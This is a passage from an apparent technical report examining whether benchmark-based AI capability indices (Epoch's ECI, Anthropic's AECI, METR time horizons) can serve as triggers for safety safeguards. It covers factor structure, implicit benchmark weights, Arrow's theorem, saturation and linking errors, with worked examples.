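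Three analyses adjust for date or size. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) fitted a straight-line time trend to each of five benchmarks and analysed how far each model scored above or below it. The correlations between all ten pairs of benchmarks stayed positive, with a mean of 0.71. *One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) did much the same with a July 2026 snapshot of Artificial Analysis's leaderboard. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) used 19 reasoning tasks from a leaderboard of open models and adjusted for parameter count, the number of adjustable values in a network and a rough measure of its size. This adjustment lowered the mean rank correlation from 0.64 to 0.48.

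| | Data | Adjusted for | Strength of general factor before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | Release date | 90% of variance | 77% |
| Zhu | 96 model configurations, 12 benchmarks | Release date | 74.5% of shared variance | 59.6% |
| Kearns | 19 reasoning tasks | Parameter count | Largest eigenvalue 11.70 | 9.34 |

(An eigenvalue measures how much variation a component captures, with each task contributing one unit.)

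In all three, the general factor shrinks by a seventh to a fifth but stays dominant. The size of the drop is uncertain. Zhu's 95% interval runs from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall, and the estimated drop grows from 15 to 24 points if each model is counted once instead of once per reasoning setting. Even so, the general factor does not collapse, which it would if the shoe-size explanation held in its pure form.

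The adjustment may also remove too much. Ruan and colleagues found that within a family of similarly trained models, their general component rises almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute (R² above 0.9). If more compute makes a model better at nearly everything, compute is a cause of general ability rather than an alternative to it. Zhu makes a similar point about release date, since newer models really are better. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) gives a reason to expect a common factor, because language models all learn mainly by predicting internet text, which could outweigh differences in their later training. This argument seems less persuasive for reasoning models, because developers choose which skills to build through reinforcement learning.

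For a trigger, though, the adjusted figures are more relevant. A developer needs an index to compare its new model with others released within a few months, rather than with a much older model like GPT-2, and the time trend doesn't help distinguish models released so close together.

### What a single number misses

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the variation in scores that the general component doesn't explain. The analysis used benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and estimated each missing score from the five most similar models. The general component captured about half the variance, less than in the studies above. Its weights were all positive and fairly even. Among the benchmarks that mattered most, they ranged from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath.

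The next component was only borderline significant against random data, but it was easy to interpret. It had positive weights on agentic benchmarks such as The Agent Company (0.42) and OSWorld (0.35), and negative weights on the video test VideoMME (−0.35) and the hardest FrontierMath problems (−0.26). The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models, hence the term "Claude-y", and the lowest was GPT-5. Such components describe relative strengths, so a "Claude-y" model is weak at maths for its general level, but not necessarily in absolute terms.

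Krakauer also found clusters beneath the general factor. With that factor removed, scores on competition maths correlated with scores on GPQA Diamond at 0.59, and scores on school arithmetic correlated with scores on coding at 0.53. Krakauer takes the negative correlations between the clusters as evidence of trade-offs, but they are mostly a product of the method. Removing an evenly weighted average from five benchmarks makes the remaining correlations average about −0.25, and Krakauer's average is −0.24. The clusters themselves are better evidence, though they come from only 19 models.

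Krakauer also suggests that the general factor is weakening. It explained 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards. The later group contains only four models, and some of the tests had become so easy by then that small score differences could have changed the ranking. The idea is worth testing on more data because, if it holds, an index becomes a worse summary just as the stakes rise.

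Multidimensional item response theory deals with these differences by giving each model several abilities instead of one. With two abilities, the input to the S-shaped curve becomes:

α_b[K_b1 × C_m1 + K_b2 × C_m2 − D_b]

K_b1 and K_b2, called loadings, determine how much benchmark b draws on each ability. A maths test might have loadings of 1 and 0, and a test of writing scientific software 0.5 and 0.5. Because the abilities are added together, strength in one can make up for weakness in the other.

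Krumdick and colleagues tested whether adding latent abilities to a general factor improves predictions of benchmark scores. They hid whole tasks, observed an AI model's answers to a small number of questions from other tasks, and predicted its scores on the hidden ones. A statistical model with a general factor and extra latent abilities had an average error below 7 percentage points across 112 hidden tasks after 16 well-chosen questions. It generally beat the one-dimensional version, and its advantage grew with more tasks and questions. With fewer than about 32 questions chosen in advance, the two did about equally well. The tasks were mostly short ones with clear answers, and the main analysis left out reasoning models, so these results provide little evidence about agentic work.

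Zhu's study addresses that question more directly. Four of its twelve benchmarks stand in for paid work: GDPval (professional tasks), Terminal-Bench, and two benchmarks in which models handle customer-service or banking workflows. Zhu wrote down the hypotheses and pass marks in advance, then ran two kinds of test.

The structural test checked whether the four work benchmarks form a factor of their own. Zhu kept a factor only if it was larger than expected from random data of the same size. On the unadjusted scores, the second-largest eigenvalue was 0.91, below the 1.57 required, so there was only one factor. The same was true after the date adjustment. By this test, the work benchmarks measure the same thing as the rest.

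Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, using either their average or three separate factors. For the work benchmarks, the average explained 77% of the variation and the three factors explained 81%. The reduction in error was small, but its 95% interval excluded zero. The three factors also predicted the eight other benchmarks better than the average did. These results came from linear methods, which fit best. With methods based on decision trees, the average predicted better than the three factors.

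These results are compatible. With 96 configurations, a factor has to be fairly large to stand out from random data, while a small but consistent improvement in prediction is easier to detect. Release date and model size alone explained 46%, so the 77% overstates how much an index adds. An index is clearly much better than release date alone, but some of its apparent success comes from distinguishing old models from new ones.

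Zhu extracted three factors anyway, and they corresponded to agentic work, academic knowledge, and hard physics and reasoning. After the date adjustment, the agentic and hard-reasoning factors correlated at 0.67. If that figure is right, either ability leaves about 55% of the variation in the other unexplained among models of similar age. No statistical rule supported three factors, so this is a rough guide at best.

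A single scale is even harder to defend when it includes people. Most humans solve nearly all the puzzles in ARC-AGI but do little better than chance on GPQA's science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern, so no single ranking of humans and models can fit both benchmarks. A four-axis extension of the ECI includes nine tiers of human test-takers, from the average person to committees of experts, and separates fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge, agentic capability and performance on old question-answering tests. It predicts held-out scores much better than a one-dimensional version.

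The four axes depend on two assumptions. Only 6% of the possible scores exist, and repeated runs settled on different axes until the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as ordinary people at every skill and that new releases in a model family tend to improve on older ones. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human tiers differently. The assumption about new releases would be awkward in a trigger, because the index should measure whether models have improved without assuming that they have.

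### What "general capability" means

Benchmark scores could share a common statistical factor without reflecting one general ability. Factor analysis alone can't establish construct validity, the degree to which a measurement captures what its name implies. Krakauer distinguishes a statistical general factor, which only summarises correlations, from a causal one, a single capacity that produces them. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether the models they studied show intelligence or mainly achievement, meaning skills and knowledge acquired through training. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* describes the trait behind the ECI as a propensity to get high scores across benchmarks, which is related to capability but not identical to it.

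Epoch AI's version of this question is the most useful for a trigger. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so developers can only improve performance on all of them at once. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but they rise together because customers want models that do everything and developers pay for each improvement. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on agentic coding didn't make its models exceptional at advanced maths. Developers' spending on specialised training data also suggests a contingent world, though such training might still generalise well.

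An index trigger could work for as long as developers keep building general-purpose models, whether or not benchmark scores reflect one general ability. But if scores rise together only because developers choose to build such models, the trigger would depend on their commercial plans, and a company could decide at any time to build something narrower. Epoch AI itself warns that highly specialised models may receive a low ECI despite being very capable in their own field.

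Topic labels aren't a reliable guide to which skills go together, either. *a fast and loose clustering of llm benchmarks*, a deliberately rough exercise with 27 benchmarks, put chess puzzles in the same group as office work and software engineering. It grouped the ECI with GPQA Diamond and competition maths, not with the agentic benchmarks. Many pairs of benchmarks had few models in common, so these groupings could be noise, but they are a reason to check how well the ECI tracks agentic ability before relying on it to measure that.

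### Two models with the same index

Suppose a developer promises to apply a safeguard once a model's index reaches 155, because it is worried about what models could do on their own in long tasks. It wants the safeguard to start when agentic ability reaches 155. To keep the arithmetic simple, the index uses only one maths benchmark and one agentic benchmark, both with a difficulty of 155 and a slope of 0.1, and its value is the ability level that best fits the two scores.

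| Invented model | Maths ability | Agentic ability | Maths score | Agentic score | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths-heavy | 165 | 145 | 73% | 27% | 155 |
| Agent-heavy | 145 | 165 | 27% | 73% | 155 |
| Agentic specialist | 130 | 165 | 8% | 73% | 151 |

The commitment requires the safeguard for both the maths-heavy and agent-heavy models, even though the maths-heavy model is ten points below the agentic level that worries the developer and the agent-heavy model is ten points above it. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, a developer whose models all had the agent-heavy profile would adopt the safeguard more than eight months late.

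The specialist model is as good at agentic work as the agent-heavy model, but its poor maths lowers its index score to 151, so the safeguard doesn't apply. A developer could therefore avoid the safeguard by neglecting maths.

Real models do differ in this way, though perhaps less neatly. *From Atomic to Agentic* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro have similar scores on ordinary maths benchmarks but differ significantly in the agentic skills needed to solve maths problems interactively. GLM-4.7 had excellent maths scores but did poorly on core agentic skills. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking also differ on competition maths despite their similar index values.

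One remedy is to set a separate threshold for each ability, so that a high enough agentic score alone triggers the safeguard. This would catch a model that specializes in agentic tasks, but it requires an agentic scale that stays stable when the data change. The four-axis model shows how difficult that is with the scores now available.

The developer could instead keep the single index and lower the threshold. With a threshold of 147, a model with the agent-heavy profile would trigger the safeguard just as its agentic ability reached 155, and one with the specialist's profile would trigger it about three points late. A model with the maths-heavy profile would trigger it at an agentic ability of 135, twenty points early. How far to lower the threshold depends on how uneven future models' abilities will be, which the developer can't learn from the index.

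## How the choice and weighting of benchmarks changes the index

The hypothetical index in the last example gave maths and agentic work equal weight because its two benchmarks had the same slope. Real benchmarks differ in slope and noise, so some count for much more than others. These weights also change when somebody adds a benchmark or a model.

### Weights that nobody chose

Once the benchmarks' difficulties, slopes and noise levels are known, a model's best-fitting capability approximately solves this equation:

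Σ (α_b/n_b²) × (s_b − expected score on b) = 0

Here s_b is the model's score on benchmark b, α_b and n_b are the benchmark's slope and noise level, and the sum runs over all the benchmarks the model took. If the model beats its expected score on some benchmarks, it has to fall short on others, with each difference weighted by α_b/n_b². Doubling the slope doubles a benchmark's weight, and doubling the noise cuts it to a quarter. The equation follows from the noise formula that Epoch AI uses, but it becomes inaccurate for scores near 0% or 100%.

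Take ARC-AGI and WeirdML again. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08. If they are equally noisy, the noise cancels out and the weights are just the slopes. Two invented models have the same scores the other way round:

| | ARC-AGI | WeirdML | Average | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 72% | 49% | 60.5% | 149.2 |
| Model B | 49% | 72% | 60.5% | 146.6 |

Model A's index score of 149.2 corresponds to expected scores of about 69% on ARC-AGI and 57% on WeirdML. Its actual scores are about 3 percentage points higher than expected on ARC-AGI and about 8 lower on WeirdML. These differences cancel out because a point on ARC-AGI counts 2.6 times as much as a point on WeirdML. The gap between models A and B equals about two months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. A trigger at 148 would apply to model A but not to model B, although nobody decided that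 abstract puzzles matter more than machine-learning tasks.

The noise estimates can matter just as much. If ARC-AGI's noise level were more than about 1.6 times WeirdML's, ARC-AGI would get less weight than WeirdML, and model B would rank higher.

A benchmark's weight in the index depends partly on how its questions are written. *A benchmark is a sensor* gives the example of someone writing a 1,000-question benchmark, who can make the questions about equally hard or vary their difficulty widely. Making them about equally hard produces a steep slope, which acts as a weight in the index.

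The weights also depend on the model's capability. The information a score carries about capability is α_b²μ(1 − μ)/(4n_b²), where μ is the expected score. For models near 145, an ARC-AGI score carries about seven times as much information as a WeirdML score with the same noise. By about 163, the two carry the same amount, because ARC-AGI is so easy for models at that level that their scores barely differ.

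According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the index gives more weight to benchmarks with the most signal, and hard benchmarks are more informative about general capability. This is true for strong models, but if two benchmarks have the same slope and noise, a model gets roughly the same index whether it gains points on the easy one or the hard one. Difficulty matters most when models have taken different tests.

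The fit treats a benchmark as noisy if the single capability number predicts its scores badly, so a benchmark that ranks models differently from the rest gets a low weight. The low weight is sensible if the benchmark is a bad test, but it may be the only good test of a skill that the others miss.

### Counting the same skill twice

Suppose somebody adds a third benchmark that duplicates WeirdML, with the same difficulty, slope, noise and scores. Model A's index falls from 149.2 to 148.6 and model B's rises from 146.6 to 147.8, although neither model has changed. A second copy would put B ahead, at 148.7 to A's 148.2.

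Duplicate benchmarks also make the index look more precise than it is, because the fit treats each score as independent evidence. A copy of ARC-AGI would narrow the uncertainty interval for these models by about a quarter without adding any information.

Partial copies of a benchmark are more common than exact copies, which are rare. The ECI, for example, includes several versions of FrontierMath. In a full fit, similar benchmarks can gain even more weight than this arithmetic suggests. If several of them draw on the same narrow skill, the estimated capability can shift towards that skill, which makes those benchmarks look less noisy and gives them still more weight.

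Setting the weights by hand, as Artificial Analysis does, lets an index's designers give a group of similar tests a single combined weight. But a test's influence on the ranking also depends on how widely models' scores vary. If an index gives two tests equal weight, and leading models score between 20% and 80% on one but between 88% and 92% on the other, the first test will almost entirely determine their ranking.

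### How Anthropic builds its index

The AECI first appeared in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic based the index on Epoch AI's method and added its own results to Epoch AI's public data. The combined dataset covered about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal to Anthropic.

Only a few models and tests connect the two data sets, so any comparison between Claude models and other companies' models depends heavily on them. If the shared tests happened to suit Claude models, every Claude model would move up relative to OpenAI's and Google's. Scores on the two scales aren't interchangeable because the connection between the data sets is, in Anthropic's word, sparse.

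Epoch AI takes a model's best score on each benchmark across all its settings, while Anthropic treats each setting as a separate model and uses the one with the highest index. A model whose best setting varies from benchmark to benchmark would therefore score slightly higher under Epoch AI's rule.

Anthropic calculated the index's error bars by refitting it 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and taking the range that covered 95% of the results. This shows whether a score depends heavily on a few benchmarks, but it understates the uncertainty that comes from the choice of benchmarks.

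Because the refits share most of their data, their spread understates how much the index would vary with a different set of benchmarks. For an estimate that behaves like an average, the spread across 80% subsamples is only about half the spread across fresh sets of benchmarks of the same size and kind. An interval taken directly from the refits, as Anthropic describes, should therefore be about twice as wide for readers to treat it as an ordinary confidence interval.

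The refits also keep roughly the same mix of subjects. If 140 of 200 benchmarks tested coding, nearly every subsample would have between 67% and 73% coding tests, so running more refits wouldn't show how the index would change if that share were 40%.

Anthropic names benchmark selection as its greatest uncertainty and says that a different reasonable selection could emphasise or de-emphasise Mythos Preview's strengths. It used what it calls the "natural" distribution of the capability benchmarks it regularly tracks, and it acknowledges that this is itself a selection. A company presumably tracks the skills it is trying to improve, so this mix probably favours its own models' strengths.

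Removing whole families of benchmarks is a better check because it changes the mix. When Anthropic did this to check the index's rate of growth, it still found a recent upturn, though the size of the upturn varied significantly across the checks.

### Why Mythos Preview seemed to be both on and above the trend

In spring 2026, two versions of the index seemed to give conflicting results for Mythos Preview. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reported an outside estimate of about 161 on Epoch AI's scale, which was on trend. On Anthropic's index, the model appeared to represent six months of progress in two months, or perhaps three.

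The first claim is easy to check roughly. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0 in November 2025. Adding 14 points a year gives 159.4 by April 7, 2026, when Anthropic published the system card. A score of 161 would be about six weeks ahead of that pace. That lead is well within the uncertainty, since Gemini 3 Pro's interval ran from 151.5 to 158.4.

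Todd couldn't get a clear explanation of the difference between the indices. His best guess was that Anthropic's index contains more agentic and coding tasks, while Epoch AI's depends more on progress in maths at the high end. This is plausible because Claude models tend to be better at agentic work than at maths for their general level, and Todd notes that Anthropic's index correlates well with METR's time horizons, which are based mostly on software tasks.

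Todd had also heard that Anthropic used the wrong anchor. Epoch AI gives the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130, but Anthropic had reportedly given that score to the updated version from October 2024, which earlier Epoch AI data put at 133.6. If GPT-5 stayed at 150, Anthropic had stretched 16.4 of Epoch AI's points into 20, which would make scores above 150 too high. A score of 161 that had not been corrected at all would fall to 159 once it was. Todd suggests that the outside estimate corrected for only part of this.

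The anchoring mistake could make Mythos Preview's score too high, but it can't explain the jump. Changing the anchors stretches the whole scale evenly, which multiplies the measured rates of earlier and later progress by the same factor. If the model made six months' worth of progress in two months on the old scale, it would also do so on the new one. A different mix of benchmarks, however, could change the size of the jump.

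A reader's comment below the article pointed out the more basic problem that both claims used the same data. The outside estimate was made by converting Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's scale so that people could compare Mythos Preview with OpenAI's and Google's models. Epoch AI has a cybersecurity score for an early version of Mythos Preview but no general ECI.

The two charts probably differ because they compared Mythos Preview with different models. If the conversion only rescaled Anthropic's numbers, it would have preserved the model's position relative to earlier Claude models. But Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with its own earlier models, while the outside chart compared it with the best models from any company. Todd notes that Anthropic had previously been behind on the ECI. A model that caught up with the industry's trend could therefore be far above Anthropic's own.

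The case doesn't show how much the choice of benchmarks matters, because nobody had scored Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's mix. A developer shouldn't treat a converted score as independent evidence of whether its model has crossed a threshold.

Models that both organisations have scored offer a better comparison. Kaplan's December figures put OpenAI's o1 and o3 at 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index. Epoch AI scored them at 142.7 and 147.1 in September. The o1 scores are nearly the same, but the o3 scores differ by about two points, so the gap between the models is 6.5 points on Anthropic's index and 4.4 on Epoch AI's. The reported anchoring mistake would lower both models' scores on Anthropic's scale, so it can't explain why o3 is higher there. Two points is within the usual uncertainty for one model's score, but it equals about seven weeks of frontier progress.

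### Old models with new scores

Old models' scores in published indices also change over time. In the earlier Epoch AI data used above for benchmark comparisons, o3 scored about 144, three points below its September 2026 score. It would have been below a trigger of 145 in the earlier edition and above it in the later one. Part of the rise may be because Epoch AI used to score each reasoning setting separately and now combines them.

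Combining results from different reasoning settings also changed one of the index's anchors, the models whose scores are fixed. When the index launched, Epoch AI assigned 150 to GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting. It now assigns 150 to GPT-5 based on its best results from all settings. If combining settings makes GPT-5 look stronger relative to other models, keeping it at 150 lowers the other models' scores.

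The set of benchmarks has also grown, from 41 in Epoch AI's *Overview* to 59 in the current list. Each addition can change the estimated slopes and noise levels of the other benchmarks, and therefore their weights.

*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) announced the index's switch to Bayesian estimation in November 2026, which changed the benchmarks' weights without adding any data. Under the old least-squares method, a given gap between a model's actual and expected scores affected the index only 36% as much when the expected score was 90% as when it was 50%, because the curve relating capability to score is flatter at 90%. The new noise formula roughly removes that difference, so easy benchmarks now affect the index more than they did.

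Two weeks after the switch, Tim H (2026) pointed out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the new index also depends on how perfect scores are handled. If Epoch AI replaced a score of 1 with 0.9999 instead of 0.999, then by its formula, on a benchmark with a noise level of 10 percentage points, a perfect score would favour an expected score of 95% over one of 90% about 16 times more strongly. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, those two expected scores are 7.5 index points apart. A model's other scores would limit the effect, but even a small shift caused by this choice would be a poor reason for a model to cross a safeguard threshold.

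Indices with explicit weights change as well, and often more abruptly. EconoTimes' *AI Index Update Bases 60% on Private Tests or Held-Out Answers* (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis added two benchmarks and upgraded three others on October 27, so more than half of the current index's nine tests changed at once. Using private tests was reasonable because they are harder to train on, but the change would have invalidated any existing threshold.

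Anyone can now check how sensitive the ECI is to the mix of subjects, because Epoch AI publishes separate maths and software engineering versions and lets users design their own. A model might have a general ECI of 155 and a maths ECI of 160, which means its maths scores are what one would expect from a model with a general ECI of 160. These versions can show that a model is stronger in one subject than another, but not whether maths is improving faster than coding over the long run, because Epoch AI scales them all to rise at the same overall pace.

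### How well different indices agree

The choice of index seems to matter little for broad conclusions. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measured how far the language models tested in 18,574 papers trailed the best available at the time. It used the ECI, then repeated the analysis with the Artificial Analysis index and with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. The lag was growing on all three scales, with a median of 10.45 points on the ECI and 94 on the Arena scale.

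Across the 53 models with both an ECI and an Arena rating, the correlation was 0.934, which is impressive because the Arena doesn't use benchmark scores. But a trigger has to classify individual models, and at that correlation, predicting one score from the other leaves a typical error of 36% of the predicted score's standard deviation. If the models' ECI scores have a standard deviation of ten points, the error in predicting ECI is about 3.6 points, or three months of frontier progress. As with the correlations between benchmarks, part of this correlation reflects release date.

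More specific results varied more between indices. When a paper had tested a weaker model than the best available from the same family, the median gap between the two was 12.63 points on the ECI but zero on the Artificial Analysis index. Gringras and Salahshoor don't identify the reason for the ties. They had also planned to compare the ECI with three other weightings of its benchmarks, including one with only coding and maths, but didn't report the results. Those comparisons would have been more useful for a trigger than the Arena one, because they change only the weights.

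### What no weighting can do

If model A beats model B on every benchmark, any set of positive weights puts A ahead. The ECI also puts A ahead in this case if both models were run on the same benchmarks, because its slopes are always positive. But if each model wins on at least one benchmark, their order depends on the weights. The right weights depend on the purpose of the index, so more data can't settle them. For example, a developer has good reason to give agentic benchmarks extra weight when it is worried about long autonomous tasks, but not when it is choosing a model to tutor maths.

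Combining benchmarks is like combining votes, with each benchmark as a voter that ranks the models. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more candidates, no method of combining rankings can satisfy four reasonable conditions at once. The method should work for any set of rankings, and it should put A above B if every voter does. Its ranking of A and B should depend only on how voters rank those two, and no single voter should always decide the result.

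The ECI uses the sizes of scores as well as their order. Amartya Sen later showed that using sizes doesn't avoid Arrow's result unless a difference on one voter's scale can be compared with a difference on another's. The ECI makes score differences comparable across benchmarks by assuming that every benchmark follows the same kind of S-shaped curve. It still doesn't meet Arrow's third condition, because results for a third model can change a benchmark's estimated slope or noise, which can change the order of A and B. A rival's release could therefore push a developer's existing model over a threshold.

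Reweighting can't make the distances between scores meaningful, because those distances depend on the assumed curve. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the ECI to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 needn't be the same improvement as going from 115 to 130. Two indices can agree because they share a measurement flaw, so agreement alone doesn't show that the distances are right.

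If the threshold is human performance, the choice and weighting of benchmarks can change the date an index crosses it by years. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) estimates that AI models have already passed every tier of human test-takers on scientific knowledge, and that they were reaching the level of a skilled generalist on agentic tasks around summer 2026. Human experts still lead on fluid intelligence, but the paper projects that models will pass the top tiers in 2027 and 2028 if the trend stays linear.

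## Saturated and contaminated benchmarks

Careful weighting doesn't help if the newest models all get similar scores on the benchmarks, or if the scores are misleading. A model's scores will be too high if test questions were in its training data, and too low if the testers gave it poor tools or too little time to work on each question.

### How a benchmark stops being informative

For a benchmark with slope α and an expected score of p, the information in a score is proportional to α²p(1 − p), which shrinks towards zero near 0% and 100%. For a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21, this is what happens as models move past its difficulty:

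| Model's index minus benchmark's difficulty | Expected score | Information, compared with a score of 50% | Standard error, compared with a score of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% | 1.0 times |
| 5 | 74% | 77% | 1.1 times |
| 10 | 89% | 39% | 1.6 times |
| 15 | 96% | 16% | 2.5 times |
| 20 | 99% | 6% | 4.1 times |

A model 15 points above a benchmark's difficulty should score about 96% on it. A developer would need about six benchmarks with scores that high to learn as much as it could from one on which the model scores 50%. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, scores on a benchmark rise from 50%, where it is most informative, to 96% in about 13 months.

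These figures assume that noise shrinks as scores approach the maximum, as it does in Epoch AI's formula, but some errors don't shrink. If scores were as noisy at 96% as at 50%, a score of 96% would carry only a fortieth as much information as a score of 50%.

Errors in a benchmark's answer key can limit how high a model scores. Suppose the key is wrong for 2% of the questions and nobody has noticed. A model that answers every question correctly then scores 98%, which the formula converts to 18.5 points above the benchmark's difficulty. Even that model could not set off a trigger 20 points above the benchmark's difficulty if this were the only benchmark used. Epoch AI rescales scores to allow for known errors, but it can't adjust for errors nobody has found.

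### What survives saturation

An index based on item response theory can still use a benchmark after newer models saturate it, because the old scores help keep old and new models on the same scale. But the index can place the newest models on that scale only if it includes benchmarks that are still hard for them, so someone has to keep writing harder ones.

Because Epoch AI requires four scores between 10% and 90%, a model that scored above 90% on all but three benchmarks would have no ECI. A trigger set at 160 would then not fire, however capable the model was. A developer could prevent this by promising to treat any model too strong to score as if it had reached 160.

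More often, the index would exist but have a wide uncertainty interval. If the developer acts on the best estimate, the trigger could fire early or late, and nobody would know which. If it acts once there is a 25% probability that the model is above the line, saturation tends to make the trigger fire earlier. Suppose the line is at 160 and the best estimate is 157. With a standard error of 2 points, the probability is 7%. With a standard error of 5 points, it is 27%, so a shortage of hard tests could be enough to trigger safeguards even though the estimate hasn't moved.

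### How far saturation has gone

How many benchmarks count as saturated depends heavily on the definition. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared the best and fifth-best scores on each of 60 text benchmarks. It rated a benchmark as highly saturated if the gap between the two scores was small compared with the gap's statistical uncertainty, and 29 of the 60 met that standard. The share was 43% among benchmarks less than two years old and 55% among those more than five years old, but the trend with age was not statistically significant.

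The figure of 29 depends on an unusual way of calculating uncertainty. Because benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to hundreds of thousands, Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the number of questions, so they treated a benchmark with 400 questions as if it had 20. If the best model scores 90% on that benchmark and the fifth-best scores 86%, the saturation index is 0.86 out of 1, which counts as high. With all 400 questions, the index would be 0.05, which counts as low. Using the full number of questions moved more than four-fifths of the benchmarks to a different category but barely changed their order from least to most saturated.

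Their measure also counts benchmarks on which the top models tie at a low score. These benchmarks may become informative again when a better model arrives.

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) used a stricter definition, counting a benchmark as saturated only if leading models scored within a few percentage points of the maximum. Of the 64 benchmarks in Zhu's capability scale, which was built to study AI prices, only three were saturated at a margin of five points and six at a margin of ten. The Akhtar definition is more relevant to a trigger, because a benchmark that can't separate the leading models can't help decide which of them has crossed a threshold. But the Akhtar count probably overstates the problem.

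A hard benchmark can also be useful for only a short time. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzle environments from the organisation ARC Prize. When it launched in March 2026, humans could solve all of the environments and frontier models scored under 1%, too close to zero for the benchmark to separate them. In November, ARC Prize verified a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models, and 70.3% with the standard setup. At least with the adapted setup, the benchmark could no longer measure further improvement in the best model.

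At its usual pace, the frontier would have gained about nine index points in those eight months. Going from 1% to 70% over nine points implies a slope of about 0.6, nearly three times ARC-AGI's. A benchmark that steep is extremely informative until models saturate it, but the frontier would go from 10% to 90% in only about six months. Training aimed at this kind of puzzle could also explain part of the rise. The slope would then be lower, and the scores would overstate the general gain.

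### The shortage of hard tasks

METR's time horizons have the same problem, although they measure difficulty in human working time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's tasks were nearly saturated by then. It had few very long tasks, and for many of those it had only rough estimates of how long a human would take.

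The top of that interval is about twelve times the bottom, or 3.6 doublings. METR's time horizons double every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), so the interval covers more than a year of progress. It also extends much further above the central estimate than below it. A trigger based on that estimate could therefore fire very late, but is less likely to fire very early.

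METR responded by adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In the title of METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe AI R&D-relevant model capabilities as "improving rapidly" and "getting harder to measure". METR also has its own capability index, the MCI, but a new index doesn't remove the need for hard tasks.

The tasks that the best models still fail tend to be hard to grade. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. In another task, models rated philosophical arguments less well than humans did. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Replacing saturated benchmarks with open-ended tasks would remove error from saturation but add error from grading,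 because these tasks require expert judges, who may disagree. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

Evaluators can also end up relying on very few tests. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results are easy to check. It based this judgment mainly on one task, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on information from Anthropic, including an interview with a researcher. An experienced evaluator can weigh such evidence, but an index formula would include the task as one useful score among dozens of saturated ones and leave out the interview.

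Some evidence suggests that measurement is better at the frontier. In Zhu's data, the typical standard error of a model's capability falls from 0.187 in the weakest fifth of models to 0.084 in the strongest. Developers and independent testers run the leading models on more benchmarks, which outweighs any other difference. This is an advantage for a trigger, since it concerns those leading models.

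But Zhu's statistical model can't show the information lost when a benchmark saturates. It converts each score to a scale without a floor or a ceiling and assumes that noise is the same everywhere on that scale, so a score of 96% carries the same amount of information as a score of 50% on the same benchmark. Under Epoch AI's noise formula, the 96% score carries less information, so the leading models' advantage would be smaller and could disappear.

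### Errors in the links between old and new tests

Because no benchmark stays useful for long, an index has to connect old tests to new ones, using either models tested on both or a few long-lived benchmarks on which many generations of models have been tested. An error in any of these links affects every later score.

An analyst might place a second test on the scale using models that also took the first, then a third using models that took the second, and so on. If four of these links each have an independent error of about 2 points, the errors partly cancel and the total error is typically about 4 points. If the errors all go in the same direction, the total is about 8 points, or nearly seven months of frontier progress.

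If the newest tests are placed too high on the difficulty scale, models that do well on them get an index that is too high and the trigger fires early, whereas placing the tests too low makes it fire late. Ho and colleagues suspected that their fit overestimated the difficulty of the newest tests, which would make a trigger fire early. Epoch AI fits all the tests together instead of linking them in a chain, but it can still compare different periods only through the models and tests they share. Fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 doesn't solve this problem, because a trigger for future models would be above both scores.

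The scale in Zhu's study depends on anchor benchmarks, which connect its old and new parts. To qualify as an anchor, a benchmark needed at least ten scores from before July 2024 and ten from after it, and it still had to distinguish the newer models from one another. Only ten of the 64 benchmarks qualified. The method fits these anchors first and holds them fixed while it places the other benchmarks, so any defect in an anchor affects the rest of the scale. Model developers had reported 40% of the anchors' scores themselves, compared with 19% for the other benchmarks.

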